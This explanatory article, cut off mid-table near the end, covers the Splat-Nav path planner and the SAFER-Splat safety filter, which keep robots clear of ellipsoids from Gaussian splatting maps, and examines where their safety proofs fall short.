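# Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat: safe robot navigation in Gaussian splatting maps, from Mac Schwager's lab

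## Gaussian splatting maps and how a robot treats them as solid obstacles

Gaussian splatting is a way of building a three-dimensional model of a place from ordinary photographs. The model, called a Gaussian splatting map (splat map for short), consists of hundreds of thousands to millions of semi-transparent ellipsoidal blobs. Drawing all the blobs from a chosen viewpoint produces a picture close to what a real camera would take there. Graphics researchers introduced the technique in 2023 for viewing scenes, and roboticists soon began using it for mapping, since a robot with a single camera can supply the photographs. But the blobs are fuzzy and have no edges, so a robot that navigates with a splat map needs a rule for deciding what is solid. Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat, two navigation systems from Stanford University, use the same rule.

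Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat both come from the Multi-Robot Systems Lab of Mac Schwager, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University. The lab mostly studies groups of robots. Stanford Bio-X, an institute with which Schwager is affiliated, mentions drone swarms that map disaster sites and cars that predict what pedestrians will do. Stanford's *Mac Schwager* page lists a 2020 drone survey of an Antarctic penguin colony. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) names him as a faculty affiliate for his work on safe coordination among aircraft, cars and robots.

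*Splat-Nav* (Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues, 2025) presents a path planner that takes a finished map, a start and a goal, and computes a smooth route that avoids every Gaussian blob in the map. A companion module works out the robot's position from its camera images. *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFER-Splat, which checks each command from a human pilot or a separate planner before it reaches the motors, and changes the command only if it is unsafe. SAFER-Splat does this while the robot is still building the map.

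### How photographs become Gaussians

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) starts from photographs of a static scene and the camera's pose (position and orientation) for each one. A standard technique called structure from motion recovers the poses by matching features between photographs, and also produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. Each point becomes an initial, round Gaussian, about as wide as the average distance to its three nearest neighbours. The computer can then adjust each Gaussian's centre $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ (size and orientation), opacity, and colour, which may vary with the viewing direction.

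The covariance needs some care. Only some matrices are valid covariances, and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that does the fitting, would soon wander off into invalid ones. Kerbl and colleagues therefore store two factors and multiply them together:

$$\Sigma = R S S^T R^T$$

Here $S$ is a diagonal matrix holding the standard deviations along three perpendicular axes, and $R$ is a rotation. Every choice of $S$ and $R$ gives a valid covariance. This form is also useful for robotics, because the three standard deviations and the rotation already describe an ellipsoid.

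To draw a picture, the renderer flattens each Gaussian into a 2D splat on the image, sorts the splats by the depth of their centres, and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\, \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of Gaussian $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity multiplied by the height of its splat at that pixel. The product is the fraction of light that gets past everything nearer to the camera. The computer then compares the rendered image with the real photograph, pixel by pixel (80% of the score) and by a measure of structural similarity (20%), and nudges every parameter to shrink the difference. Every 100 rounds it also copies or splits Gaussians in badly reconstructed regions and deletes the nearly transparent ones. In the 2023 experiments this ended with one to five million Gaussians per real scene, after roughly half an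 hour to 40 minutes on one graphics card. Fitting has become much faster since. Kerbl (2025), in *The Impact and Outlook of 3D Gaussian Splatting*, describes a neural network that predicts the Gaussians directly from two to four photographs in about 0.23 seconds.

That score measures how accurate the images are, not where the surfaces are, so fitting won't correct a wrong arrangement of blobs that produces the right images. Kerbl and colleagues acknowledge that geometry may end up in the wrong place, because many 3D arrangements project to the same 2D picture.

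This can happen because of how Gaussians are rendered. Kerbl explains that the renderer flattens each Gaussian to zero thickness along the ray and places it at the depth of its centre. Stretching a Gaussian along one camera's line of sight therefore does not change that camera's image, and only photographs from other angles can reveal the stretch. A wall that the camera saw only from the front could have Gaussians that bulge into the room without making the fit worse. Kerbl and colleagues also report floaters, which are Gaussians stuck in empty space close to the cameras. Such errors may never show in the images, but they matter to a drone that has to fly through that space.

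### Why the lab moved from NeRFs to splats

Schwager's lab built two earlier planners in this line of work that used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), an older scene model than splats, in which a neural network takes a position and returns the colour and density there. Timothy Chen, the doctoral student who is first author on both splat systems, also co-wrote the NeRF papers, according to Stanford University's *Timothy Chen* page.

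The first planner, NeRF-Nav, is described in *Vision-Only Robot Navigation in a Neural Radiance World* (2021). It represents the robot's body as a finite set of points, reads the NeRF's density at those points along a candidate path, and adjusts the path to minimise a total collision penalty, replanning as new camera images arrive. Because the method penalises collisions but doesn't forbid them, the optimiser can settle on a path that clips an obstacle if every nearby alternative scores worse. The SAFER-Splat paper states that NeRF-Nav has no safety guarantees and is slow to converge.

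It was also unclear how to tell from a NeRF's density whether a point is solid. Density describes how likely a point is to stop a ray of light, and the NeRF-Nav paper says it is "not obvious" how this relates to whether matter occupies the point.

*CATNIPS* (Chen, Culbertson and Schwager, 2023) addressed this problem by converting a NeRF into a Poisson point process, a random scatter of points with a known expected number in any region. If the expected number inside the robot's body is $\Lambda$, the chance that the body contains no points is $e^{-\Lambda}$. In the simplest reading, where one point inside the body counts as a collision, $\Lambda = 0.01$ means about a 1% chance of collision. The user sets an acceptable probability, CATNIPS marks the cells of a 3D grid in which the robot would exceed it, and a search followed by curve fitting finds a smooth path through the remaining cells.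 Collision probability thus became a constraint on the path instead of a penalty to minimize. The probability is still computed from the NeRF, so it will be wrong if the NeRF is wrong about the room.

A splat map is already a list of ellipsoids with known centres and axes, so a planner can read obstacles directly from the stored parameters instead of querying a neural network at point after point. Ellipsoids are also convex (a straight line between any two points in one stays inside it), which makes it much easier to prove that a robot will miss them. Speed was another reason to use splats instead of NeRF maps. Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues observe in the April 2024 preprint of *Splat-Nav* that planning and localization methods for NeRF maps generally do not run in real time.

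The preprint also claims that the splat is more accurate than a NeRF, based on a synthetic model of Stonehenge whose true surface is known. The error measure is the Chamfer distance, which combines the average distance from points on the reconstructed surface to the true surface with the average distance from points on the true surface to the reconstructed one. The splat scored 0.031 with 3 million mesh vertices, and the NeRF scored 0.081 with 4 million points.

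That is a fair argument for switching, but it is weaker than it looks. The comparison covers one computer-generated scene and sets a mesh from the splat against a point cloud from the NeRF. Chen and colleagues note that NeRF geometry suffers especially when outliers haven't been removed from the point cloud, and a few stray points far from any stone can raise an average considerably. Splats' explicit geometry is a stronger argument for using them.

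### Where a blob ends

A Gaussian never quite reaches zero. It thins out with distance from its centre and goes on forever, so taken literally every Gaussian fills the whole room. To get an obstacle, somebody has to pick a distance and declare that the blob stops there. The Splat-Nav paper does this with an inequality. The collision ellipsoid of Gaussian $j$ is the set of points

$$\mathcal{E}_j = \{x \in \mathbb{R}^3 : (x-\mu_j)^T \Sigma_j^{-1} (x-\mu_j) \le \chi^2_3(\gamma)\}$$

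The left-hand side is the squared distance of $x$ from the centre, measured in standard deviations rather than metres, so a step along a short axis counts for more than the same step along a long one. The right-hand side is the cutoff, the squared distance that encloses a chosen share $\gamma$ of the Gaussian's mass, given by the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The half-axes of the ellipsoid are the three standard deviations in $S$, each multiplied by $\sqrt{\chi^2_3(\gamma)}$. The planner treats the union of these ellipsoids as occupied and everything else as free.

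The inequality does not include opacity, so the robot treats every Gaussian that survived the pruning as solid, however faint. For floaters, this is cautious but blocks space that is actually empty.

The size of each ellipsoid then depends on $\gamma$, and the lab has changed its value. The April 2024 version of Splat-Nav used 99%, because the renderer of Kerbl and colleagues skips any Gaussian whose 99% region misses the camera's field of view. Chen and colleagues took the 99% ellipsoids to be all the geometry the fit had learned, and set the cutoff there "to be safe with respect to the entirety of the supervised scene". The latest version sets $\gamma$ to 0.2, the 1σ cutoff, so each ellipsoid ends one standard deviation from its centre along each axis. SAFER-Splat also uses 1σ.

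The two numbers describe very different obstacles.

| | 1σ cutoff | 99% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Gaussian's mass inside | about 20% | 99% |
| Squared distance, $\chi^2_3(\gamma)$ | 1 | 11.34 |
| Reach along each axis | 1σ | about 3.37σ |
| Volume, relative to 1σ | 1 | about 38 |
| Light blocked at the outline by a fully opaque Gaussian | about 61% | about 0.3% |

The region within one standard deviation of the centre holds only 20% of a Gaussian's mass in three dimensions, compared with 68% in one dimension, because three-dimensional space has far more volume away from the centre than near it. Each ellipsoid's volume grows by a factor of 38, which is 3.37 cubed, but the occupied space as a whole grows by less because neighbouring ellipsoids overlap.

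A flat Gaussian on a wall might have standard deviations of 10 cm along the wall and 1 cm out of it. At 1σ, it becomes a disc-like solid that sticks out 1 cm and reaches 10 cm sideways from its centre. At 99%, those distances grow to 3.4 cm and 34 cm. Over a whole map, the larger solids can close a gap that a drone could really fly through.

The last row of the table is an argument against using 1σ ellipsoids as obstacles. Its values follow from the blending formula, in which a splat's opacity falls off as $e^{-d^2/2}$ at $d$ standard deviations from its centre. An opaque Gaussian still blocks more than half the light at the outline of its 1σ ellipsoid, but at the outline of its 99% ellipsoid it contributes less than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A robot that avoids only the 1σ ellipsoids may therefore pass through space where the map visibly renders something.

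Chen and colleagues accept this because the 1σ ellipsoids match the map's rendered depth, which is the distance to the nearest surface as computed from the same Gaussians. The check is sensible, and it suggests that the 99% solids stuck out well beyond the surfaces in the images. But because rendered depth comes from the map, the match shows only that the solids fit the surfaces where the map places them, and a surface in the wrong place would still pass the test. Chen and colleagues left calibrating the cutoff to future work.

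The SAFER-Splat paper describes the 99% ellipsoid as the minimal geometry of a splat and says that a robot which keeps a positive distance from that geometry is guaranteed to be safe with respect to the map. But a paragraph later it adopts the smaller 1σ ellipsoid. The proofs for both systems still hold, because a different cutoff only rescales every $\Sigma_j$ and the proofs apply to ellipsoids of any size. The change does affect what "safe" means, since a path that provably avoids every 1σ ellipsoid may pass through several of the 99% ellipsoids.

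CATNIPS let users set the acceptable risk as a probability of collision. The splat systems have an adjustable setting too, $\gamma$, which is the share of each Gaussian's mass that lies inside its ellipsoid. A larger $\gamma$ gives a wider margin, and the April 2024 preprint suggests giving different Gaussians different values where parts of the map are less certain. But $\gamma$ does not measure collision probability, so setting it to 0.99 does not give a flight a 99% chance of avoiding collision.

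### Safe on the map and safe in the world

A robot is *safe on the map* if its body touches no collision ellipsoid, and *safe in the world* if it touches no physical object. The proofs for Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat cover only safety on the map, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the Splat-Nav paper: "we cannot avoid what we cannot see".

Two further conditions must hold before safety on the map means safety in the real world. First, every physical surface the robot might reach must lie inside the union of the ellipsoids, or within any extra margin the robot keeps. A pane of glass that produced no Gaussians violates this condition, and so does a person who walks in after the photographs are taken, because an ordinary splat map represents a static scene. Second, the robot's estimate of its own position must be accurate. A drone whose estimate is off by 10 cm can keep a 5 cm clearance on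 the map and still scrape a real wall.

Errors in the other direction are less dangerous. A floater in the middle of a corridor makes the robot detour or give up even though the space is free. To allow for the more dangerous errors, SAFER-Splat adds a buffer to the robot's radius, meant to cover errors in both the reconstruction and the position estimate. Chen and colleagues give no formula for the buffer's size and advise choosing it from knowledge of the setting.

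## Splat-Plan: planning a collision-free path through the ellipsoids

Splat-Plan, the path planner inside Splat-Nav, first finds a rough path on a grid. It then builds a safe corridor around that path from a chain of overlapping flat-sided regions that contain no obstacles. Finally, it fits a smooth curve inside the corridor. A map contains so many ellipsoids that the planner needs a very fast way to check whether the robot overlaps one.

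### Testing whether two ellipsoids overlap

Chen and colleagues enclose the robot in an ellipsoid as well, usually a sphere, so that every collision check compares two ellipsoids. They take the check from a 2012 paper by Gilitschenski and Hanebeck on detecting faults in Kalman filters, which estimate a system's state from noisy measurements. Let the robot be a sphere of radius $\kappa$, and let $d$ be the vector from the centre of Gaussian $j$ to the centre of the robot. For any number $s$ between 0 and 1, define

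$$K(s) = d^T \left[\tfrac{1}{1-s}\Sigma_j + \tfrac{1}{s}\kappa^2 I\right]^{-1} d$$

where $\Sigma_j$ already includes the cutoff, so that its ellipsoid ends where the squared scaled distance equals 1. The two bodies are disjoint if and only if some $s$ in $(0,1)$ gives $K(s) > 1$.

A sphere looks the same from every direction, so the calculation can use the Gaussian's own axes, and the matrix inverse turns into three ordinary fractions:

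$$K(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{s(1-s)\, d_i^2}{(1-s)\kappa^2 + s\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the ellipsoid's half-length along axis $i$ and $d_i$ is the part of $d$ along that axis.

A single $s$ with $K(s) > 1$ is enough to show that the robot and the ellipsoid don't overlap. Every point in space can be given two scores: its squared distance from the Gaussian's centre, scaled so that the ellipsoid's surface scores 1, and its squared distance from the robot's centre, scaled in the same way. A point inside both bodies has two scores of at most 1, so any weighted average of them is also at most 1. $K(s)$ is the lowest value that this average takes anywhere in space when the weights are $1-s$ and $s$. If $K(s)$ is above 1, the average is above 1 everywhere, so no point can lie in both bodies. Gilitschenski and Hanebeck stated parts of the theory without proof, and *ANCER* (2021), which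 uses the test for another purpose, supplies the missing proofs.

Take a robot of radius 0.25 m and an ellipsoid that reaches 0.5 m from its centre towards the robot, with the two centres 0.76 m apart along that axis. The surfaces are 1 cm apart, so there is no collision. The formula becomes

$$K(s) = \frac{0.76^2\, s(1-s)}{0.25^2(1-s) + 0.5^2 s}$$

At $s = 0.5$ this gives about 0.92, which is inconclusive. At $s = 1/3$ it reaches its peak of about 1.03, which shows that the robot is clear. For two bodies lined up along one axis, the peak is always the squared ratio of the centre distance to the summed half-lengths, here $(0.76/0.75)^2$. If the centres had been 0.74 m apart, the peak would have been about 0.97, and no value of $s$ would have shown that the robot was clear.

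Splat-Plan looks for the peak by bisection. $K$ is concave, so it rises to a single peak and then falls, and the slope at any point shows which side the peak is on. The search starts at $s = 0.5$, checks the slope, discards the half of the interval that cannot contain the peak, and repeats. In the example, it computes $K(0.5) = 0.92$, then $K(0.25) = 0.99$, then $K(0.375) = 1.02$. The third value is above 1, which shows that the robot does not intersect the ellipsoid.

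Stopping the search early can't miss a collision, because a real collision keeps $K$ at or below 1 for every $s$. But the search may stop below the peak and report a collision that isn't there, as it would at $s = 0.5$, and the planner would then give up some free space. Chen and colleagues use ten halvings, which puts $s$ within about 0.0005 of the best value. In the example, that leaves false alarms only for gaps of less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

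Chen and colleagues chose this overlap test over alternatives such as the GJK algorithm because a graphics card can run the same short search on many ellipsoids at once. GJK also computes the distance between the two bodies, which the planner does not need.

### From a position to a line segment

Checking positions one at a time leaves gaps between them, and a thin obstacle could sit in a gap. Splat-Plan therefore tests whole line segments. Write the robot's position as $x_0 + t\delta$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and let $M(s)$ be the inverse matrix in the first formula. For a fixed $s$, $K$ is then a quadratic in $t$ with a single lowest point:

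$$\hat t(s) = -\frac{(x_0-\mu_j)^T M(s)\,\delta}{\delta^T M(s)\,\delta}$$

If $\hat t$ falls outside the segment, the planner uses the nearer endpoint. The result is the position along the segment where the robot comes closest to failing the test for that $s$. The planner then runs the bisection as before, recalculating the worst position at each step.

If, for some $s$, the lowest value of $K$ on the segment is above 1, the robot can move from one end to the other without touching the ellipsoid. Conversely, every clear segment has a single $s$ that works for its whole length. Chen and colleagues prove this with Sion's minimax theorem, which lets them swap the minimum over $t$ and the maximum over $s$ because $K$ is concave in $s$ and convex in $t$. The segment test is therefore exact too, apart from the same harmless rounding.

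### A rough path on a grid

Chen and colleagues divide the space into cubic cells (voxels), mark the occupied ones, and run Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route through the free cells. They prefer this to the RRT family of planners, which grow a random tree of segments from the start until one reaches the goal. RRT planners eventually find a path if one exists, but there is no useful limit on how long that takes.

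Testing every cell against every ellipsoid would be slow, so the planner instead draws a box around each ellipsoid, with sides parallel to the grid, reaching $\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}$ from the centre along each grid axis $i$. It cuts the box into pieces smaller than a cell and marks every cell that contains a corner of a piece. A piece that small can't overlap a cell without having a corner in it, so no occupied cell is missed. The planner then expands the marked region by the robot's radius, so that the robot's centre can safely be in any cell that remains free.

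The boxes can be much bigger than the ellipsoids. The flat Gaussian from the earlier example reaches 10 cm along a wall and 1 cm out of it. If the wall stands at 45 degrees to the grid, the Gaussian's box reaches about 7 cm from the centre along both horizontal grid axes. Diagonal walls therefore come out thicker than walls that line up with the grid. The extra thickness cannot make a path unsafe, but it can close a narrow gap and leave Dijkstra's algorithm with no route. Chen and colleagues note that a more sophisticated subdivision would waste less space.

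### Building the safe corridor

The grid path is made of short straight segments with sharp corners, which a drone would fly badly. So the planner uses it only as a seed, and builds regions around it that leave room for a smoother path.

For each segment, Splat-Plan first draws a box around the segment and considers only the ellipsoids at least partly inside it. Every face of the box is at least $v_{\max}^2/(2a_{\max})$ plus the robot's radius from the segment. The fraction is the distance the robot needs to stop from top speed $v_{\max}$ at its greatest deceleration $a_{\max}$.

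Each remaining ellipsoid can supply a flat plane that separates it from the segment. The overlap test has already produced everything the plane needs. Let $x^*$ be the worst position on the segment, $d = x^* - \mu_j$, and $k = \sqrt{K(s^*)}$, where $s^*$ is the value that the bisection found. The safe side of the plane is

$$d^T M(s^*)\,(x - \mu_j) \ge (1+\epsilon)\,k$$

where $x$ is any candidate position for the robot's centre and $\epsilon$ is a small buffer. Fixing $s$ at $s^*$ defines an enlarged ellipsoid that contains every position in which the robot would touch the Gaussian. With $\epsilon = 0$ the plane just touches this enlarged ellipsoid on the side facing the robot, so everything beyond the plane is safe.

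In the earlier example, the plane is 0.75 m from the Gaussian's centre, which is the half-length plus the robot's radius, and the robot's centre is 1 cm beyond the plane. If the search had stopped at $s = 0.375$, the plane would have been at about 0.753 m, which is slightly more cautious but still valid. The buffer has to stay small here, because an $\epsilon$ above about 0.013 would push the plane past the robot's centre. Chen and colleagues prove that the plane keeps the whole segment on its safe side, not just $x^*$. Each region therefore contains its whole segment, and because neighbouring segments share an endpoint, their regions overlap there and form a connected corridor.

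The planner adds planes greedily, because a plane for every ellipsoid would shrink the region needlessly and slow down the final optimisation. It starts with the ellipsoid with the smallest $K(s^*)$, adds its plane, discards every ellipsoid wholly behind that plane, and repeats with the rest until none are left. After finishing a region, it builds another only when the seed path leaves that region. Using fewer regions speeds up the final optimisation but gives the curve less room and makes it less smooth.

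The paper's formula for discarding Gaussians omits a necessary safety margin of one robot radius. The planes limit where the robot's *centre* may go, so the robot's side may still reach a Gaussian just behind a plane. The safety proof covers only the full set of planes, one per ellipsoid, before any are discarded. Shifting the plane by the robot's radius before discarding anything would fix this with little drawback.

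### A smooth curve inside the corridor

The last stage runs one Bézier curve through each region of the corridor. A Bézier curve is a moving weighted average of a few control points:

$$x_p(t) = \sum_{m=0}^{M} \beta^m(t)\, c_p^m, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

where $c_p^m$ are the control points of curve $p$ and the weights $\beta^m(t)$ are never negative and always add up to 1. The curve starts at the first control point, ends at the last, and bends towards those in between.

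An average of points in a convex region also lies in that region, so if all the control points of a curve lie inside their region of the corridor, the entire curve does too. The planner can therefore keep the whole curve safe by enforcing a finite list of linear inequalities, one for each pair of control point and bounding plane. Checking the curve only at sampled positions could miss collisions between them.

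Within those limits, the planner chooses control points that minimise the sum of squared distances between neighbours, which keeps the path short. It also fixes the start and goal, and joins consecutive curves smoothly by matching their positions and derivatives up to a chosen order. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which existing solvers can solve quickly and reliably.

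The full version of the problem also requires the path to obey the robot's dynamics, but the fast version omits this constraint. Splat-Nav relies instead on quadrotors being differentially flat, meaning that a smooth enough position curve determines the tilt and thrust needed to follow it. But the motors may not be able to supply that thrust, and the quadratic program doesn't limit speed or acceleration. The planner sets the time for each curve by dividing the length of the matching stretch of seed path by the desired top speed, so the drone flies at roughly that speed. The proof shows that the curve is collision-free, which protects the drone only if its controller keeps it on the curve.

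### What the proofs cover

Splat-Plan's main guarantee is soundness, meaning that a robot that exactly follows any curve the planner returns never touches a collision ellipsoid. If the discarding step leaves the margin described above, this holds at any grid resolution and after any number of bisection steps, because coarse settings only make the planner more cautious.

The guarantee of completeness, meaning that the planner finds a path whenever one exists, is much weaker. Chen and colleagues claim it only in the limit where the grid cells shrink to zero size and the numbers of bisection steps and control points grow to infinity. With finite settings, each stage can fail. Dijkstra's algorithm may find no route on a coarse grid, an unfinished bisection may produce a plane that cuts off the seed path, and a curve with too few control points may not bend enough to fit the corridor.

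Even the limiting claim has a gap in its proof, which assumes that a finer grid converges to the true free space. Dividing the box around an ellipsoid into smaller pieces doesn't change the total space they cover. Under the paper's procedure, the occupied region would therefore shrink only as far as these boxes, and a diagonal passage between two slanted walls could stay closed at every resolution. A simple fix would be for the planner to drop the pieces that don't touch the ellipsoid.

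### Simulations

Chen and colleagues tested the planner in four scenes, one computer-generated and three filmed with a phone. They built a dense and a sparse map of each. According to the code's documentation, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, they made the sparse maps by penalising opacity during fitting, which favours fewer Gaussians.

| Scene | Origin | Gaussians (dense map) | Gaussians (sparse map) | Robot radius (scene units) | Grid cells |
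|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonehenge | Computer-generated | 116,000 | 12,000 | 0.01 | 150³ |
| Statues | Real | 201,000 | 18,000 | 0.03 | 100³ |
| Flightroom | Real | 281,000 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 100³ |
| Old Union | Real | 525,000 | 87,000 | 0.01 | 100³ |

The software scales each scene to fit a cube two units wide, so the radii are not in metres. In each of the eight maps, the planner had to connect 100 pairs of start and goal points spread around a circle at the edge of the scene.

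The experiments compare Splat-Plan with six other planners: RRT*, a random-tree planner that keeps improving its path; NeRF-Nav, the lab's earlier planner that penalises collisions; and four planners built on a 2017 corridor method for point clouds by Liu and colleagues. The simplest point-cloud planner treats the centres of the Gaussians as the obstacles. Another samples 20 points from the surface of each ellipsoid. A third takes its seed path from Splat-Plan's grid but still builds the corridor from the centres, and the most conservative one also shrinks that corridor to allow for the size of each ellipsoid. All four use Splat-Plan's curve optimiser, so the comparison isolates the effect of using points instead of solid ellipsoids.

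Splat-Plan returned a path in all 800 cases, and every path kept a positive distance from the ellipsoids. NeRF-Nav also always returned a path, but some of its paths were unsafe. The point-cloud planners sometimes collided and sometimes found no path. Splat-Plan's paths were about as short as theirs or shorter, so it did not stay safe by taking long detours. Blank surfaces explain much of the difference between Splat-Plan and the point-cloud planners. A few large Gaussians can cover a plain wall, which leaves wide gaps between the points at their centres.

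Chen and colleagues measured clearance as the distance to the splat's own ellipsoids, because the three real scenes had no ground-truth mesh and the surfaces they reconstructed with standard software were poor. The experiment therefore tested Splat-Plan on the property it is built to guarantee, while the point-cloud planners had to avoid ellipsoids that their point clouds only partly captured. Splat-Plan's perfect score is good evidence that the code provides the proven guarantee, but it doesn't show that the paths would miss the real statues.

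Clearance from the Gaussians is a poor substitute for clearance from the object. *2DGS-Planner* (Park, Seo and Myung, 2026) tested planners that avoid each flat Gaussian out to 1σ, and checked their paths against separate reference meshes. With its largest roadmap, one such planner produced a path that passed this strict check for 27 of 50 start–goal pairs in Stonehenge and 9 of 50 in a reconstruction of a real site in Tokyo. In some of the other cases, the planner found no path at all. The paper did not test Splat-Nav, whose maps use a different kind of Gaussian.

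### Speed and memory

The published version of Splat-Nav reports replanning at more than 2 Hz, which means computing a complete new path in under half a second. The point-cloud planners ran at a similar speed after Chen and colleagues rewrote them to run on a graphics card for a fair comparison.

Splat-Nav ran somewhat slower in a later test by another group. Gomez Andreu, Martinez Cuenca and colleagues (2026), in *FOCI*, ran it on a laptop in a Stonehenge map of 138,000 Gaussians, where it took an average of 0.76 seconds per path. Their own planner, FOCI, took 0.78 seconds and found shorter paths, 0.88 times the scene's diagonal against 1.01 for Splat-Nav. The four-legged robot they used is longer than it is wide, and FOCI can turn it to fit through a gap. Splat-Nav models the robot as an ellipsoid with a fixed orientation, so it needs more room than the robot occupies. But FOCI only penalises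 overlap with obstacles, and its developers report that it occasionally returns a path that collides. Splat-Nav guarantees collision-free paths, which is part of the reason they are longer.

*CollisionSplatting* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2026) compared Splat-Nav's overlap test with its own collision measure on a Stonehenge map of about 200,000 Gaussians and found the two about equally accurate. Splat-Nav's test checked about 162 robot positions per second and the newer measure checked 215,579, but Splat-Nav's test was run on one position at a time and the newer measure on batches of 4,096. That works out to about 6 milliseconds per call for Splat-Nav's single position and 19 milliseconds for a whole batch with the newer measure. Batching matters a great deal for planners that try thousands of random motions, but less for Splat-Plan, which tests a few dozen segments against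 nearby ellipsoids.

Memory is a harder limit. In Old Union, the largest map, the planner used about 3.1 GB on the graphics card, with 1.6 GB for the splat and 1.5 GB for the grid. A million yes-or-no cells would fit in about a megabyte, so most of the grid's 1.5 GB is presumably working space for cutting up the boxes. Elsewhere in the paper, Chen and colleagues put the requirement at about 10 GB and acknowledge that many drones cannot carry the hardware for it. *PolyMerge* (Hong, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by merging the ellipsoids into a much smaller set of flat-sided solids that still covers all of them. This lets a palm-sized Crazyflie drone avoid obstacles using only its onboard computer.

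## SAFER-Splat: correcting unsafe commands while the map is being built

Splat-Plan needs a finished map and a known goal. A drone exploring an unfamiliar building has neither, because a pilot steers it from moment to moment and the map grows as the camera moves. SAFER-Splat (Simultaneous Action Filtering and Environment Reconstruction) handles this case with a safety filter, a controller that replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

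### Control barrier functions

The filter is built on a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h$ of the robot's state that is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The set of safe states is called forward invariant if a robot that starts in it never leaves, meaning $h$ never drops below zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which requires only that $h$ not be falling wherever $h = 0$. A robot that followed this rule alone could fly at full speed up to a wall and would then have to stop dead. The modern rule limits how fast $h$ may fall everywhere, in its simplest form by

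$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Take a robot that can set its velocity directly, let $h$ be its distance from a wall, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. At 1 m from the wall the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s, and at 10 cm at up to 10 cm/s, so it slows down smoothly and never arrives. If a gust pushes it past the boundary, $h$ is negative and the same inequality forces $h$ to rise, which brings the robot back.

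At every time step, the filter finds the command $u$ closest to the desired command $\bar u$ among those that satisfy the inequality. This is a quadratic program, like the last stage of Splat-Plan, but with only a few unknowns.

A drone is harder to protect because its motors control acceleration. Its velocity at any instant is already fixed, so if $h$ depends only on position, no command can change $\dot h$ right away. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, deal with this by applying the rule twice. Define

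$$\psi = \dot h + \alpha h$$

which is negative when the drone is approaching too fast for its distance. Then limit how fast $\psi$ may fall, with $\dot\psi \ge -\beta\psi$ for a second positive constant $\beta$. Written out, the condition is

$$\ddot h + (\alpha+\beta)\,\dot h + \alpha\beta\, h \ge 0$$

and $\ddot h$ does depend on acceleration. If $\psi$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, so $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ always holds and $h$ stays non-negative too. Xiao and Belta's theorem therefore has two starting conditions, $h \ge 0$ and $\psi \ge 0$. The drone must start in a safe place and must not be approaching an obstacle too fast.

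### A barrier for every Gaussian

SAFER-Splat gives each Gaussian its own barrier, based on the distance between the robot's centre $p$ and the nearest point $y$ of the collision ellipsoid. A CBF requires a measure of how the clearance changes as the robot moves, which Splat-Plan's yes-or-no overlap test doesn't provide. Chen and colleagues tried measuring distance in standard deviations, but dropped this because it made the filter behave too badly.

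In the Gaussian's own axes, with half-lengths $S_i$, the nearest point has coordinates

$$y_i = \frac{S_i^2\, p_i}{\lambda + S_i^2}$$

for some number $\lambda$ that puts $y$ exactly on the surface:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{S_i^2\, p_i^2}{(\lambda + S_i^2)^2} = 1$$

The left-hand side falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, so exactly one value satisfies the equation, and a bisection search finds it. A graphics card runs this search for all the Gaussians in parallel. In the earlier example, where the ellipsoid reached 0.5 m towards a robot centred 0.76 m away, this gives $\lambda = 0.13$. The nearest point is then 0.5 m from the ellipsoid's centre and 0.26 m from the robot's centre.

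The barrier is

$$h = \pm d^2 - (r+\epsilon)^2$$

where $d$ is the distance, $r$ is the robot's radius and $\epsilon$ is the safety buffer. The sign is plus when the robot's centre is outside the ellipsoid and minus when it is inside, so $h$ keeps falling as the robot sinks deeper. With a radius of 0.25 m and no buffer, the example gives $h = 0.0676 - 0.0625 = 0.0051$ square metres, which is just safe.

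Chen and colleagues model the drone as a double integrator, a point whose acceleration $u$ the controller sets directly. For a robot outside the ellipsoid, the condition on $h$ becomes

$$2(p-y)^T\big(u + (\alpha+\beta)v\big) \ge -v^T H v - \alpha\beta h$$

where $v$ is the velocity and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $h$, which describes how the squared distance curves. Both $H$ and the direction $p-y$ come from formulas once the search has found $\lambda$. The inequality is linear in $u$, so each Gaussian rules out all the accelerations on one side of a flat plane.

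A map of 200,000 Gaussians produces 200,000 such planes, but most lie behind others and rule out no additional accelerations. The filter discards these redundant planes, about 99.9% of the total, which would leave roughly 200. To find the redundant planes quickly, the filter needs one acceleration already known to be allowed, which the safety theorem provides.

### Testing the safety theorem

The theorem states that a robot in a safe position always has an allowed command, namely

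$$u = -(\alpha+\beta)v$$

which means braking in proportion to speed. This command makes the left-hand side of every constraint zero. The right-hand side is never positive, because $h$ is positive and the squared distance to a convex body never curves downwards. One command therefore satisfies every constraint at once, however the ellipsoids are arranged. It also shows how to respect the drone's limits: the braking never exceeds the maximum acceleration $a_{\max}$ as long as $\alpha+\beta \le a_{\max}/v_{\max}$, where $v_{\max}$ is the top speed.

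Chen and colleagues conclude that a robot in a safe position stays safe, but this does not follow, because they leave out Xiao and Belta's condition on $\psi$. For example, suppose a drone is 1 m from a flat wall and approaching it at speed $v$, with $r+\epsilon = 0.2$ m and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, so that $h = 0.96$. The least braking that satisfies the constraint is then $2v - v^2 - 0.48$.

| Approach speed | Least braking required | $\psi$ at the start | If the pilot pushes as hard as the filter allows |
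|---|---|---|---|
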